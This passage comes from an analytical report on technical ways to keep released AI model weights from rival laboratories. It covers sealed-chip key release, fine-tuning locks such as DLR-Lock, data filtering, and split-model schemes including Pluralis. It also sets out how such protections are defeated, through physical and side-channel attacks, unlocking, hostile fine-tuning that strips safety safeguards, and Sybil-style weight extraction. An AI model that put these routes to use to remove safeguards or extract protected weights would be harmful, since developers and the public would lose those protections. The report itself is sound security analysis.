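A working version of the original token design would be a much more serious obstacle. A developer without tokens would have to distill the model, probably by buying answers through other companies, as it would with a hosted service. Honest users could still keep their data on their own machines, which a hosted service doesn't allow.

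OML 1.0 takes away much of that advantage, because companies have to send every query to the platform. A hospital that chose the model to keep patient data in-house would have to send that data out with its queries. It would also have to sign a licence and put down a deposit. It could instead download a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 without doing either.

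## Encrypted weights that run only inside sealed chips

The original OML design needs a way to run weights that the user can never read. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs code and holds keys out of reach of the machine's owner, even if the owner controls the operating system. A developer could encrypt a model's weights, let anyone download the file, and release the decryption key only to machines with such chips. The weights are readable inside the chip, so the model runs almost normally, without the enormous slowdown of homomorphic encryption.

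### From the encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a procedure for running encrypted weights only inside sealed chips. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a similar design.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and approves a program to run them. It gives a key server the decryption key, the conditions for releasing it, and a hash of the program, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
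2. The customer copies the encrypted weights to a machine and starts the program with the sealed mode switched on in both the processor and the AI chip (GPU).
3. A verification server sends the machine a fresh random number. The chips return signed statements that contain this number, the program's hash, and details of the hardware and its settings. This is attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
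4. The verification server checks the signatures and compares the details with a list of approved values. It rejects a machine with an altered program, unapproved firmware or a disabled security feature.
5. The key server confirms who the customer is and sends the key in a form that only the sealed program can open.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions. The customer never sees the weights, and the owner never sees the questions.

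The owner can later set the key server to refuse a customer, a chip or a version of the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the owner must block retired versions, since one with a known flaw could otherwise still obtain the key. A refusal takes effect only when a machine next requests the key, so a machine already running can continue until someone switches it off, unless the owner has written the program to renew its permission regularly and stop if it can't.

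If sealed models needed their keys renewed regularly, a government could disable them on customers' own machines. For example, if Anthropic's customers had held sealed copies in June 2026, the Commerce Department could have ordered Anthropic to stop renewing their keys.

### Where a country rule would enter

NVIDIA's procedure checks the customer's identity and the state of the hardware, but includes no country rule. An owner could add one by checking the buyer, the chip or the location.

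The buyer's identity is the easiest thing to check. The owner can ask for company records, but a Chinese laboratory could apply through a subsidiary or front company in another country, so the check's reliability depends on how well the owner researches who controls its customers.

Each chip signs its attestation reports with its own key, which NVIDIA certifies. The model's owner could therefore keep a list of approved chips and release the model's decryption key only to them. A chip's signature is much harder to fake than a company name, but it doesn't show who owns the chip now or who is sending it questions.

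Internet addresses are easy to disguise, so a stronger way to check a chip's location is to time its signed reply to a server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Seoul, the chip could still be in Beijing. Ruling out Beijing would require a reply within about 6 milliseconds, so the owner would need servers fairly close to its customers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives location tracking built into chips its lowest readiness rating, which is reserved for technology without even a working prototype.

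The target developer could still use the model even if all three checks worked. A laboratory in Hangzhou could set up a company in Singapore, buy an approved server there and send it questions from China. The buyer and the server would both be in Singapore, and the chip would be an approved one. The laboratory would get the model's answers but not its weights.

### What is on sale

NVIDIA sells GPUs with a confidential-computing mode, which runs work inside a trusted execution environment. Some accounts of this approach still say it can't protect large models because no suitable GPUs are on sale, but that is out of date. Intel's attestation service covers two of these GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* also list the RTX Pro 6000, and Google Cloud offers machines that use it in this mode.

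According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, its software for such systems is ready for production use in regulated industries. Research and trials are free, but production use requires a licence. Other chip designers offer less consistent support. The blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* noted that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing.

Confidential computing mode slows models down only slightly if engineers set it up well. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger slowdown when a single H100 handled many requests at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same B200 server with the mode on and off.

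| Chip | Task | Lost throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | running language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| H100 | running models of 7 and 30 billion parameters under load | 11.5–20.2% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| B200 | running models, well configured | about 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | running models on standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
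| Eight B200s | training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPU's calculations lose almost no speed. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data that travels between chips. On the B200, each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the mode on and 3.45 with it off. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands per step, a step took 2.41 times as long with the mode on when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled into one. Bundling doesn't remove the added delay in traffic between GPUs, which is why training slows down more.

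Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure, and they tested only speed, not security. They also used only one server at a time. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would just fit if compressed to four bits per parameter, which would take 1.2 terabytes. At eight bits it would need a second server, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much encrypting traffic between servers slows the model down.

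Companies have started using the mode to put closed models on customers' premises. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would offer Google's Gemini this way. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the product as a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that can run disconnected from the internet. The product was then in preview, with general release expected in June or July. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said customers would get the full Gemini. Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* identifies the version on Dell's servers as Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models.

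According to NVIDIA, SpaceXAI planned to deliver its Grok models the same way. The speech company ElevenLabs lets customers run its models on their own servers using key-release software from Fortanix. These products are for businesses that want to keep their data in-house, and none of the companies presents them as a way to exclude foreign developers. Driggers in fact hopes to sell Gemini servers in countries where Google has no data centre.

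### Who has to be trusted

The owner of the weights has to trust the chip maker. NVIDIA builds the GPU and certifies its signing key. It also publishes the approved values, runs a verification service and keeps the list of withdrawn certificates, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains. The owner can have Intel verify the GPU instead, but the evidence still comes from a chip that NVIDIA made and certified. If the keys behind those certificates leaked, someone could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one.

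This dependence would matter more to a Chinese developer that wanted to keep a model from American teams. The current systems use products from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, which are all American companies. The developer would have to trust them with its weights or find a Chinese chip with comparable protection.

The owner also has to trust whoever runs the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the cloud company could then decrypt the weights itself. The owner can run its own key server instead, but building one securely is difficult. NVIDIA's procedure uses an on-premises key server, which suits a bank that wants no outside connection. But a customer that controls the server may be able to obtain the key if only software rules protect it. To exclude a foreign laboratory, the owner would have to keep control of the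 key server and require customers' machines to connect to it.

### When the adversary has the machine

Confidential computing works best against people who can reach a machine only through its software, such as a cloud company's administrators. A foreign laboratory that bought a server would also have physical access to it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the threats its design does not protect against. It also lists side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through signals such as timing or power use.

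A national laboratory could spend months attacking the sealed chips, hire specialists and buy spare servers in case it damaged some. It would need to succeed only once, because it could then copy the readable weights without limit, and withdrawing the key would no longer help. The excludability ratio would be zero, however much money and time the attack had taken.

Researchers have published weaknesses in confidential-computing hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, concludes that it secures bulk data but not always the information around it. NVIDIA's documentation excludes side channels and physical attacks from what the product promises to protect against, and Intel and AMD have taken a similar position on physical attacks. Makers can repair some flaws with new firmware, and the owner of the weights can then refuse keys to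 machines that haven't installed it. This protects weights that haven't been released yet, but not weights that someone has already extracted.

Sellers sometimes promise more. VentureBeat reports that even physical possession of the Gemini server gives no access to the weights. According to Driggers, the model disappears when the power goes off, and a machine that detects tampering shuts down and has to go back to the supplier. These features probably stop a curious customer, but they help against a state-backed team only if the machine detects the attack in time.

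In guidance cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND calls for protecting weights from the most capable states with chips that resist physical attack and encryption keys that never leave the sealed environment. An owner could also keep the machines in guarded buildings in countries it trusts, but that would be close to an ordinary hosted service.

Once the encrypted file is published, a target developer could download it and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption, though by then the model might be years old and of little value. An owner can reduce this risk by sending the file only to approved customers, but this makes the release less open.

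### What users can no longer do

NVIDIA promotes sealed delivery by saying that a hosted service protects the owner's model, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. This comparison leaves out most of what people do with open weights.

Researchers and other users can query a sealed model, but they can't study its weights to learn how it works or to test whether it descends from another model. Customers may be able to examine the program that runs the model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend allowing this. Examining the program can show that it doesn't leak their data, but reveals little about the model.

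Customers can fine-tune the model only if the owner's program supports it. NVIDIA mentions protecting customers' fine-tuning data when it describes on-premises Gemini, so some customers may be able to adapt the model. But they couldn't merge it with another model, change its design or publish the result unless the owner allowed it. If the adapted weights also stayed sealed, customers would lose their improvements when the owner withdrew the key.

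A sealed model works only as long as its owner keeps approving it and the customer has a supported chip, whereas an open-weight model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. A university might accept that dependence for a single experiment, but a country building a national model would probably prefer an open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek. Many universities and start-ups would also struggle to afford the smallest Gemini package, which is an eight-GPU server.

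Distillation is harder to detect than on a hosted service because customers' questions are hidden from the owner. The owner could write limits into the program and withhold token probabilities, but strict limits would also inconvenience honest customers. As with OML, distillation would limit the excludability ratio even if the chips were perfect.

### Models tied to particular hardware

Developers might instead make the model itself depend on particular hardware, so that even a leaked, unencrypted copy would be hard to use on other chips. For example, the model's calculations could rely on how long an approved chip takes to perform certain operations. This approach would not require a key server.

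Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include models that run only on specific hardware among the tools governments might use to stop dangerous AI from spreading. They give these models the same low readiness rating as location tracking in chips. They claim only that a stolen model could not easily be run without the required hardware. A strong team could study how the weights depend on the chip, imitate the chip in software, or train the model further until it worked on other hardware. The lock would therefore have to survive further training by a laboratory with its own cluster.

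## Released weights built to resist further training

Some researchers have tried to make openly released weights hard to retrain, rather than keeping them from the user in a sealed chip. Anyone could download such a model, run it on ordinary hardware and study it without a key server or permission token. But a team that tried to fine-tune it would get poor results or need far more computing than usual.

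### Blocking one skill or all further training

Most research in this field has the narrower goal of stopping people from teaching a model one dangerous skill or removing its safeguards. SOPHON, an early example from 2024, simulated the fine-tuning someone might use to teach a model a restricted subject, and trained the model so that such fine-tuning would achieve little. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues presented in 2025, applied a similar idea to language models by simulating attempts to remove the safeguards and training the model to keep them.

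Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* that the developer has to know in advance what to block, and often needs examples of it. A rival laboratory would mostly fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, such as programming, reasoning or its own language. A model that resisted training in weapons design would still be a good base for all of these. To stop the laboratory from building on the release, the developer would have to block all further training for everyone.

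### What a lock has to achieve

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by researchers at Apple, defines the problem formally. The owner starts with an ordinary model f and applies a locking mechanism, which may use some private information s. The result is a locked model g, which the owner publishes. Before any fine-tuning, g must be almost as good as f on every task. It must also cost more to adapt. For every new task and every level of performance p,

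C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

where C is the cost, in hours of GPU time, of the cheapest way to bring a model up to that level, and κ is a number greater than 1 called the locking factor. If κ is 10, a job that takes 50 GPU-hours on the ordinary model takes at least 500 on the locked one. "Cheapest" covers every possible method, including undoing the lock first.

The definition assumes an adversary who has the published weights and knows exactly how the lock works, but doesn't have s. Cryptographers have long judged their designs this way because secret methods tend to leak. The definition also assumes that the adversary's budget is far below the cost of pretraining a comparable model or distilling one from g.

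Every lock depends on that last assumption. A team that can afford to pretrain an equivalent model doesn't need the locked one, and a team that can afford distillation needs only the locked model's outputs, which anyone can collect if the model runs normally. At best, then, a lock makes adapting a model as expensive as replacing it. A lock could fully satisfy the definition and still fail to exclude a laboratory like Moonshot, which could afford to replace a model the size of Qwen3-235B.

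### Early attempts to slow all training

Many different sets of weights make a network compute the same function, but some are much harder to train than others. In a simple network, the owner can divide the weights of one layer by 100 and multiply those of the next by 100. The outputs stay the same, but small changes to the first layer now have a hundred times the effect, which makes training slow or unstable. However, anyone who examines the weights can see the imbalance and correct it.

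*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate version. It increased the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. This was meant to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. Several of the same researchers were less hopeful in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026), which found that no existing method of resisting training came with a theoretical guarantee. According to the Apple paper, they also acknowledged that an adversary who knew about this kind of lock could easily reverse it. They suggested that researchers turn to cryptography or to changes in a model's architecture.

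The Apple researchers see a more basic difficulty, which is that an owner has to use training to find weights that resist training. They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using three learning rates and 29 different penalties for being easy to train. Suitable weights existed, since the rescaling trick produces them, but none of the runs found any without changing what the network computed.

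### Locking by changing the architecture

In May 2026 the Apple researchers published DLR-Lock, which changes the structure of the network to exploit a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. During training it needs those results again, because it works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each weight.

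A language model alternates attention layers with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every feed-forward block with a chain of about 140 thin layers that together have about as many weights as the original block. Each thin layer calculates

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ Uᵢ σ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the list of d numbers that represents the token, and norm rescales it. The matrix Vᵢ compresses the list to r numbers, σ is a simple curved function, Uᵢ expands the result back to d numbers, and αᵢ sets how much of that output to add. In the smallest model, d is 1,024 and r is 32.

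The chain does about as much arithmetic as the original block, so in principle running the model takes little extra compute. But training requires storing intermediate results from all 140 layers, and the memory needed grows roughly in proportion to d/r. A team can save memory by recalculating these results as needed, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

To make the swap, the owner first trains each chain separately to copy the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together until the whole model's next-token probabilities are close to the original's.

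The researchers locked three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and three similarly sized models they had pretrained themselves. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. It also shows how much more it cost to fine-tune each locked model on Wikipedia text than to bring its unlocked version to the same quality.

| Model | MMLU before locking | MMLU after locking | Extra arithmetic | Extra GPU time |
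|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 36.8% | 6.4 times | 109 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 48.5% | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Apple's 0.6B | 24.8% | 23.1% | 3.3 times | 62 times |
| Apple's 1.7B | 24.7% | 24.2% | 4.2 times | 48 times |
| Apple's 8B | 24.7% | 24.4% | 3.1 times | 40 times |

The arithmetic and GPU-time columns are best read as a range. The arithmetic is a minimum because better code can't reduce it. The GPU time is closer to a maximum because the researchers measured it with unoptimised software. Their special code makes the locked model run faster but doesn't speed up training. A strong laboratory would probably write its own training code and end up somewhere in between.

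Qwen3-8B, the best model tested, lost the most quality. Its MMLU score fell by 15 points, which would be hard to accept in a model meant to compete with other open releases. The researchers attribute the loss to giving every model the same 0.82 billion tokens of second-stage training, regardless of size, and to not having Alibaba's training data. Their own models, locked with the data they had been trained on, lost at most 2.9 points on any test, but they were already scoring at chance level on MMLU, so that test could not show a loss in quality. An owner willing to spend more on locking would probably lose less quality, though nobody has shown this with a strong model.

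Locking also slows the model in normal use. With the special code, the locked Qwen3-8B took 22 per cent longer to process a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, and 2.35 times as long when the same number of tokens was split into many short prompts. The owner can reduce the delay by using fewer, thicker layers, but this also reduces the extra memory and time that locking adds to training.

The protection varied with the task. On Wikipedia text, the locked models never matched the unlocked ones, however long the researchers trained them. On programming code, the locked models matched them after training on about one and a half times as much data. They learned to tell positive from negative film reviews in about as many training steps as the unlocked models, but each step took longer.

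The length of the chain explains the slow training but not the poorer results. When the researchers replaced each block with a single layer, the model's quality levelled off at the same point as with 142 layers. They attribute this plateau to the unfamiliar architecture. Another possible reason is that the new parts had trained on only about 3 billion tokens over the two stages, compared with 140 billion for the blocks they replaced. If so, an owner who locked the model more thoroughly would also make it easier to fine-tune well.

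### The price for a frontier laboratory

Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on 100 million tokens normally takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a lock multiplied that by 189, the highest figure in the table, fine-tuning would still take only 0.05 per cent of the computing used to train the model. A lock would hinder continued pretraining more. Training on 500 billion tokens takes 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and a factor of about 73 would make it take as much computing as training the model from scratch.

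A laboratory planning that much training would do better to undo the lock first. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* estimates that unlocking Qwen3-0.6B takes at least 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP its owner would use to lock it, and about 50 times the compute for a single fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment stopped, so a complete recovery would take more.

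The researchers point out that this is about a fifth of the most efficient amount of compute for training a model of that size. But Alibaba trains its small models for far longer than is efficient, because they take little compute to run afterwards. If Qwen3-0.6B was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-235B, its training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute reported for recovery would then be 0.006 per cent of that, an excludability ratio of almost zero.

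Undoing the lock took about as much compute as applying it. If that held for larger models, an owner who wanted recovery to take a tenth of the original training compute would have to use nearly that much on the lock. Recovery also has to be done only once, because a state-backed laboratory could unlock a model and give it to every company in its country.

The size of the strongest models also makes a lock against further training less useful. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models already takes substantial computing and expertise. They therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Those groups could also best afford the extra cost that a lock would add to fine-tuning.

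### How protections have held up in outside tests

The results for DLR-Lock come from its own developers, and developers of earlier protections have often overestimated how well their methods work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning. Developers often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers tested such methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many common safeguards failed within dozens. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

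Even a protection that held for thousands of training steps might delay an adversary by only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars to overcome, according to the survey. That could discourage a casual user but would make no difference to a laboratory.

Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several protections in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and also warned against relying too heavily on them in their current state. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that no existing measure for open-weight models can guarantee safety, though several together can reduce the risk. Developers seldom publish tests of how well their models resist hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues knew of such tests reported before release.

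### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer can also remove a subject from the training data so the model never learns it. This has lasted better than most attempts to suppress knowledge after training. Casper and colleagues report that some models trained on filtered data withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. One project's filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

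Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and much less well for simple behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. The results also depend on how developers filter, and one filter was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. A filtered model could still answer questions about a subject missing from its training data when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper. Some subjects are also hard to separate, such as attacking computer systems and defending them, which Tencent tried to separate for Hy4.

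None of this stops a foreign laboratory from building on the model, which remains as easy to fine-tune as any other. The laboratory gets everything the developer left in and can train the model on what was left out if it has the data and computing power. The developer could also leave out commercially valuable subjects, but its domestic customers would get the same weaker model.

### The cost to other users, and keys that restore fine-tuning

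DLR-Lock makes fine-tuning harder for everyone, whatever their purpose. Even at the lowest GPU-time figure in the table, a university that needs one GPU for a day to adapt an ordinary model might need it for more than a month to adapt a locked one. Methods that normally need fewer computing resources don't avoid the problem. Many small teams use LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. With the researchers' usual settings, LoRA training of the locked 0.6-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte H100 unless they recalculated intermediate results, which is slower.

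Tse and colleagues list adaptation to less widely spoken languages and to specialised professional work among the main benefits of open weights. Singapore's SEA-LION and the Japanese models built on Qwen and DeepSeek depend on such further training. A model that resists it would be a poor base for them unless its owner gave their developers a way to bypass that resistance.

Wang and colleagues designed a method called Private Mask Pre-Training to make a released model hard to fine-tune without a secret key. After a short warm-up, the owner picks the 70 per cent of the weights that matter most to learning and trains only those, leaving the other 30 per cent at their random starting values. The owner then publishes all the weights but keeps secret the list of which ones were trained, called the mask. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask changes both groups, which disturbs what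 the model has learned. Approved users receive the mask so that they can change only the trained weights.

In one test, models with 1.1 billion parameters had to judge whether a sentence answered a question. An ordinary model scored 79.4 per cent after fine-tuning, and a masked model fine-tuned without the key scored 63.8 per cent. Fine-tuning with the key gave better results than without it on most tasks, but Wang and colleagues say it only partly repairs the damage. Approved users would therefore also start from a worse base than an ordinary open model.

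These experiments were very small. Based on the paper's training settings, each 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 164 million tokens, and before fine-tuning it scored close to chance on several tests. The Apple researchers object that such scores can't show whether the mask harms a model's normal quality, because a model that has learned so little has little quality for the mask to damage.

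A key also means the owner must again decide whom to trust. The mask is a fixed list, so the owner can't change or cancel it after publishing the model. If one approved user leaks it, everyone can use it. DLR-Lock has no such key, but the model's owner could give approved users the original, unlocked model. That would restore fine-tuning completely, but a single leak would make the lock useless.

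## Pluralis: a shared model that no participant holds whole

Once a strong laboratory has a complete set of weights, it can work on removing a lock for as long as it likes. Developers who train a model together could prevent this by dividing the weights among themselves so that the full set is never in one place. They would run the model jointly, and outsiders could use it only with their cooperation. Pluralis Research has designed such a scheme for large networks of strangers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied a simpler version in 2018.

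### DeepMind's split model

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examines whether two parties could train a model that neither could use without the other's consent. Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. They train the model as follows.

1. Alice runs a training example through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations.
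2. Bob runs the activations through his layers, measures the error in the answer, and works backwards to find out how to change his weights.
3. Bob sends Alice the gradients at the boundary, and she uses them to calculate the changes to her own layer.

Bob holds almost the whole model, so he might try to replace Alice's layer by retraining. Martic and colleagues call this the model-completion problem. They give the attacker all the training data and every weight except the missing ones, and measure how hard the problem is as

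H = C′ / C

where C is the number of training steps the original model needed to reach a given level of performance, and C′ is the number the incomplete model needs with the fastest available method. H can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always start again from scratch. The excludability ratio applies the same idea to any kind of attack.

Martic and colleagues trained a model, reset one layer to random values and retrained it. For image recognition, they trained AlexNet and ResNet50 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, they trained agents to play Atari video games and to act in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The table shows the median amount of retraining needed to regain the model's full original performance with the best method they tried.

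| Model | Task | Layer reset | Weights in it | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | first layer | 9,536 | 35% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | largest block tested | 6,039,552 | 36% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | first layer | 34,944 | 39% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | largest layer | 16,781,312 | 41% |
| A3C | Atari | first layer | 8,192 | 66% |
| A3C | Atari | layer that chooses the move | 9,216 | 29% |
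| A3C | Atari | largest layer | 1,179,648 | 33% |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | first layer | 432 | 44% |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | largest layer tested | 3,538,944 | 49% |

The size of the missing part made little difference. Its function and position mattered more, at least for A3C, whose first layer took more than twice as much effort to recover as a layer of similar size near the output. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so resetting the first layer disrupts them all. Position mattered much less in ResNet50, whose skip connections add a block's input to its output, so information can pass around a damaged part.

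Reinforcement learning models were generally harder to complete because a damaged agent plays badly and stops gathering useful experience. When Martic and colleagues let an Atari agent called Rainbow keep recordings of the trained agent's play, the training needed to recover its first layer fell from 71 to 52 per cent of the original amount.

Language models probably resemble ResNet50 more than the game-playing models, because they have skip connections and learn mostly from text that an attacker can collect without the missing layer. Regaining 90 per cent of ResNet50's original improvement took only 2 to 15 per cent of the training it had first needed to reach that level.

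The compute figures for recovery are also upper limits, because Martic and colleagues tried only four retraining methods and thought much faster ones likely. Even 40 per cent of the compute used to train a model like Qwen3-235B would be well within the budget of a laboratory like Moonshot.

### The costlier alternative

Secure multi-party computation protects a shared model much better. The parties split every weight into shares that look random. For example, three parties could split the number 7 into 41, 88 and 78, which add up to 207, and agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum. An attacker with one share learns nothing about the number, however much computing power it has. The parties can add and multiply shared numbers without putting the shares together. But a target developer that joined through several front companies could combine their shares.

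Martic and colleagues estimate that each multiplication takes more than 24 times the computing, plus at least 16 bytes of traffic. At that rate, the 22 billion multiplications Qwen3-235B needs for one token would require about 350 gigabytes of traffic. Methods that multiply whole matrices at once need far less traffic, but the parties still have to communicate throughout the calculation. Homomorphic encryption needs less communication but is slower still. Dividing a model by layers adds almost no overhead, because the parties do the same arithmetic as for an undivided model and exchange only activations and gradients.

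### Why Pluralis wants to keep the weights apart

Pluralis has a commercial reason to split models among participants. Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* objects that outsiders can't take part in developing the next Llama model and that open-source AI depends on rich companies giving weights away. Pluralis wants many people and companies to train large models together over the internet and share the income.

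*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* proposes giving each participant part-ownership of the model in proportion to the computing they supply. Owners would hold credentials that let them query the finished model or sell that access. This reward is meant to attract far more computing than volunteers offer. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at less than a hundredth of the computing power of the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

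The credentials would lose their value if any participant could leave with a complete copy of the model. That participant could run it in an ordinary data centre, more cheaply than the network can on scattered computers, and undercut everyone else. Pluralis therefore needs to keep the full weights from every participant, foreign or domestic. A foreign laboratory, however, would be a much stronger adversary than the design was meant to handle.

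### Collecting a model one stage at a time

Pluralis's method, Unextractable Protocol Models (Long and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), divides a model into S consecutive stages of one or more layers each. A computer that holds stage 3 receives activations from stage 2 and passes its results to stage 4. The network keeps R copies of each stage, so it can work on many examples at once and doesn't lose a stage when someone disconnects. It assigns computers to stages at random and doesn't reveal which stage each one holds.

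A participant with few computers will almost never hold every stage at once. But it can save a copy of its stage, leave, rejoin under a new name and get a different stage. If it does this often enough, it will eventually have the whole model. Attacks that rely on false identities are usually called Sybil attacks, and Long and colleagues call this one a piecewise Sybil attack.

The remedy is to keep changing the weights so that pieces from different times don't fit together. A small example shows how. Suppose stage 1 ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix V, and stage 2 begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. With a semicolon between the rows, let

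V = [2 0; 1 1] and U = [1 1; 0 3]

If stage 1 has calculated the pair (1, 2), multiplying it by V gives (4, 2). Stage 2 multiplies that by U and gets (4, 10).

The holder of stage 1 now picks a random matrix A and calculates its inverse A⁻¹, the matrix that undoes it:

A = [0 1; −1 0] and A⁻¹ = [0 −1; 1 0]

Stage 1 replaces V with VA = [0 2; −1 1], and stage 2 replaces U with A⁻¹U = [0 −3; 1 1]. Both then delete A and its inverse. The pair (1, 2) now becomes (−2, 4) between the stages, but the result is still (4, 10), because

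(VA)(A⁻¹U) = VU

An attacker who had saved the old V and later obtained the new U would get (2, −10), which is wrong.

In a real model these matrices have thousands of rows and columns. The network changes them at every boundary at regular intervals, and each change starts a new time step. Participants on either side of a boundary see the random matrix while they apply it, so an attacker with pieces from two consecutive steps can undo the one change between them. If the pieces are further apart, the attacker lacks at least one of the matrices, so newcomers must wait two steps before joining.

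Skip connections, which made ResNet50 easier to repair, help the defence here. They carry activations across a stage, so some of the weights in a transformer's stage depend on the random matrices at both ends. An attacker therefore can't combine halves of a stage taken at different times. It needs every stage from within the same three consecutive steps, and can then convert them all to match the middle step.

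### The chance of extracting the model

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chances from its share p of all the computers in the network. Without the changing matrices, the chance of collecting all S stages within T steps is roughly

(pRT)^S

With them, it is roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Here 3pR approximates the chance of holding a given stage at some point in a three-step period, and T steps contain T − 2 such periods.

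Suppose the attacker has 1 per cent of the computers, and the network has eight stages with four copies of each. Over 1,000 steps, pRT is 0.01 × 4 × 1,000 = 40. The approximation is meant for values well below 1, so 40 means the attacker is almost certain to succeed. With the changing matrices, 3pR is 0.12, and the attacker's chance of success is 998 × 0.12⁸, or about 0.00004.

At one change every 30 seconds, though, 1,000 steps last only 8 hours and 20 minutes, while a finished model might be in service for months. The next table uses the full formula,

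1 − (1 − q^S)^(T−2), where q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

which gives slightly lower values than the approximation when p is small and still works when it is large. All the rows assume that the network uses the changing matrices.

| Attacker's share | Copies of each stage | Stages | Time | Chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 8 | 1,000 steps | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 4 | 8 | one year | 0.03 |
| 1% | 4 | 32 | one year | practically zero |
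| 1% | 100 | 32 | 1,000 steps | almost certain |
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 1,000 steps | almost certain |
| 10% | 4 | 32 | 1,000 steps | 0.02 |
| 10% | 4 | 32 | one year | almost certain |

Adding stages protects the model, but adding copies of each stage weakens that protection, because every copy gives the attacker another opportunity. This is a problem for a growing network, which uses new participants to run extra copies. Long and colleagues expect a network to have between 3 and 100 copies of each stage, and say that 3pR should stay below about 0.2. With 100 copies, a participant with 0.1 per cent of the computers would exceed that limit.

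An attacker may also not need every stage. In the eight-stage example, the chance of getting at least seven in time over 1,000 steps is about 0.002, some 60 times the chance of getting all eight. An attacker with seven stages would have to retrain the missing one, which is DeepMind's model-completion problem.

### When a state joins the network

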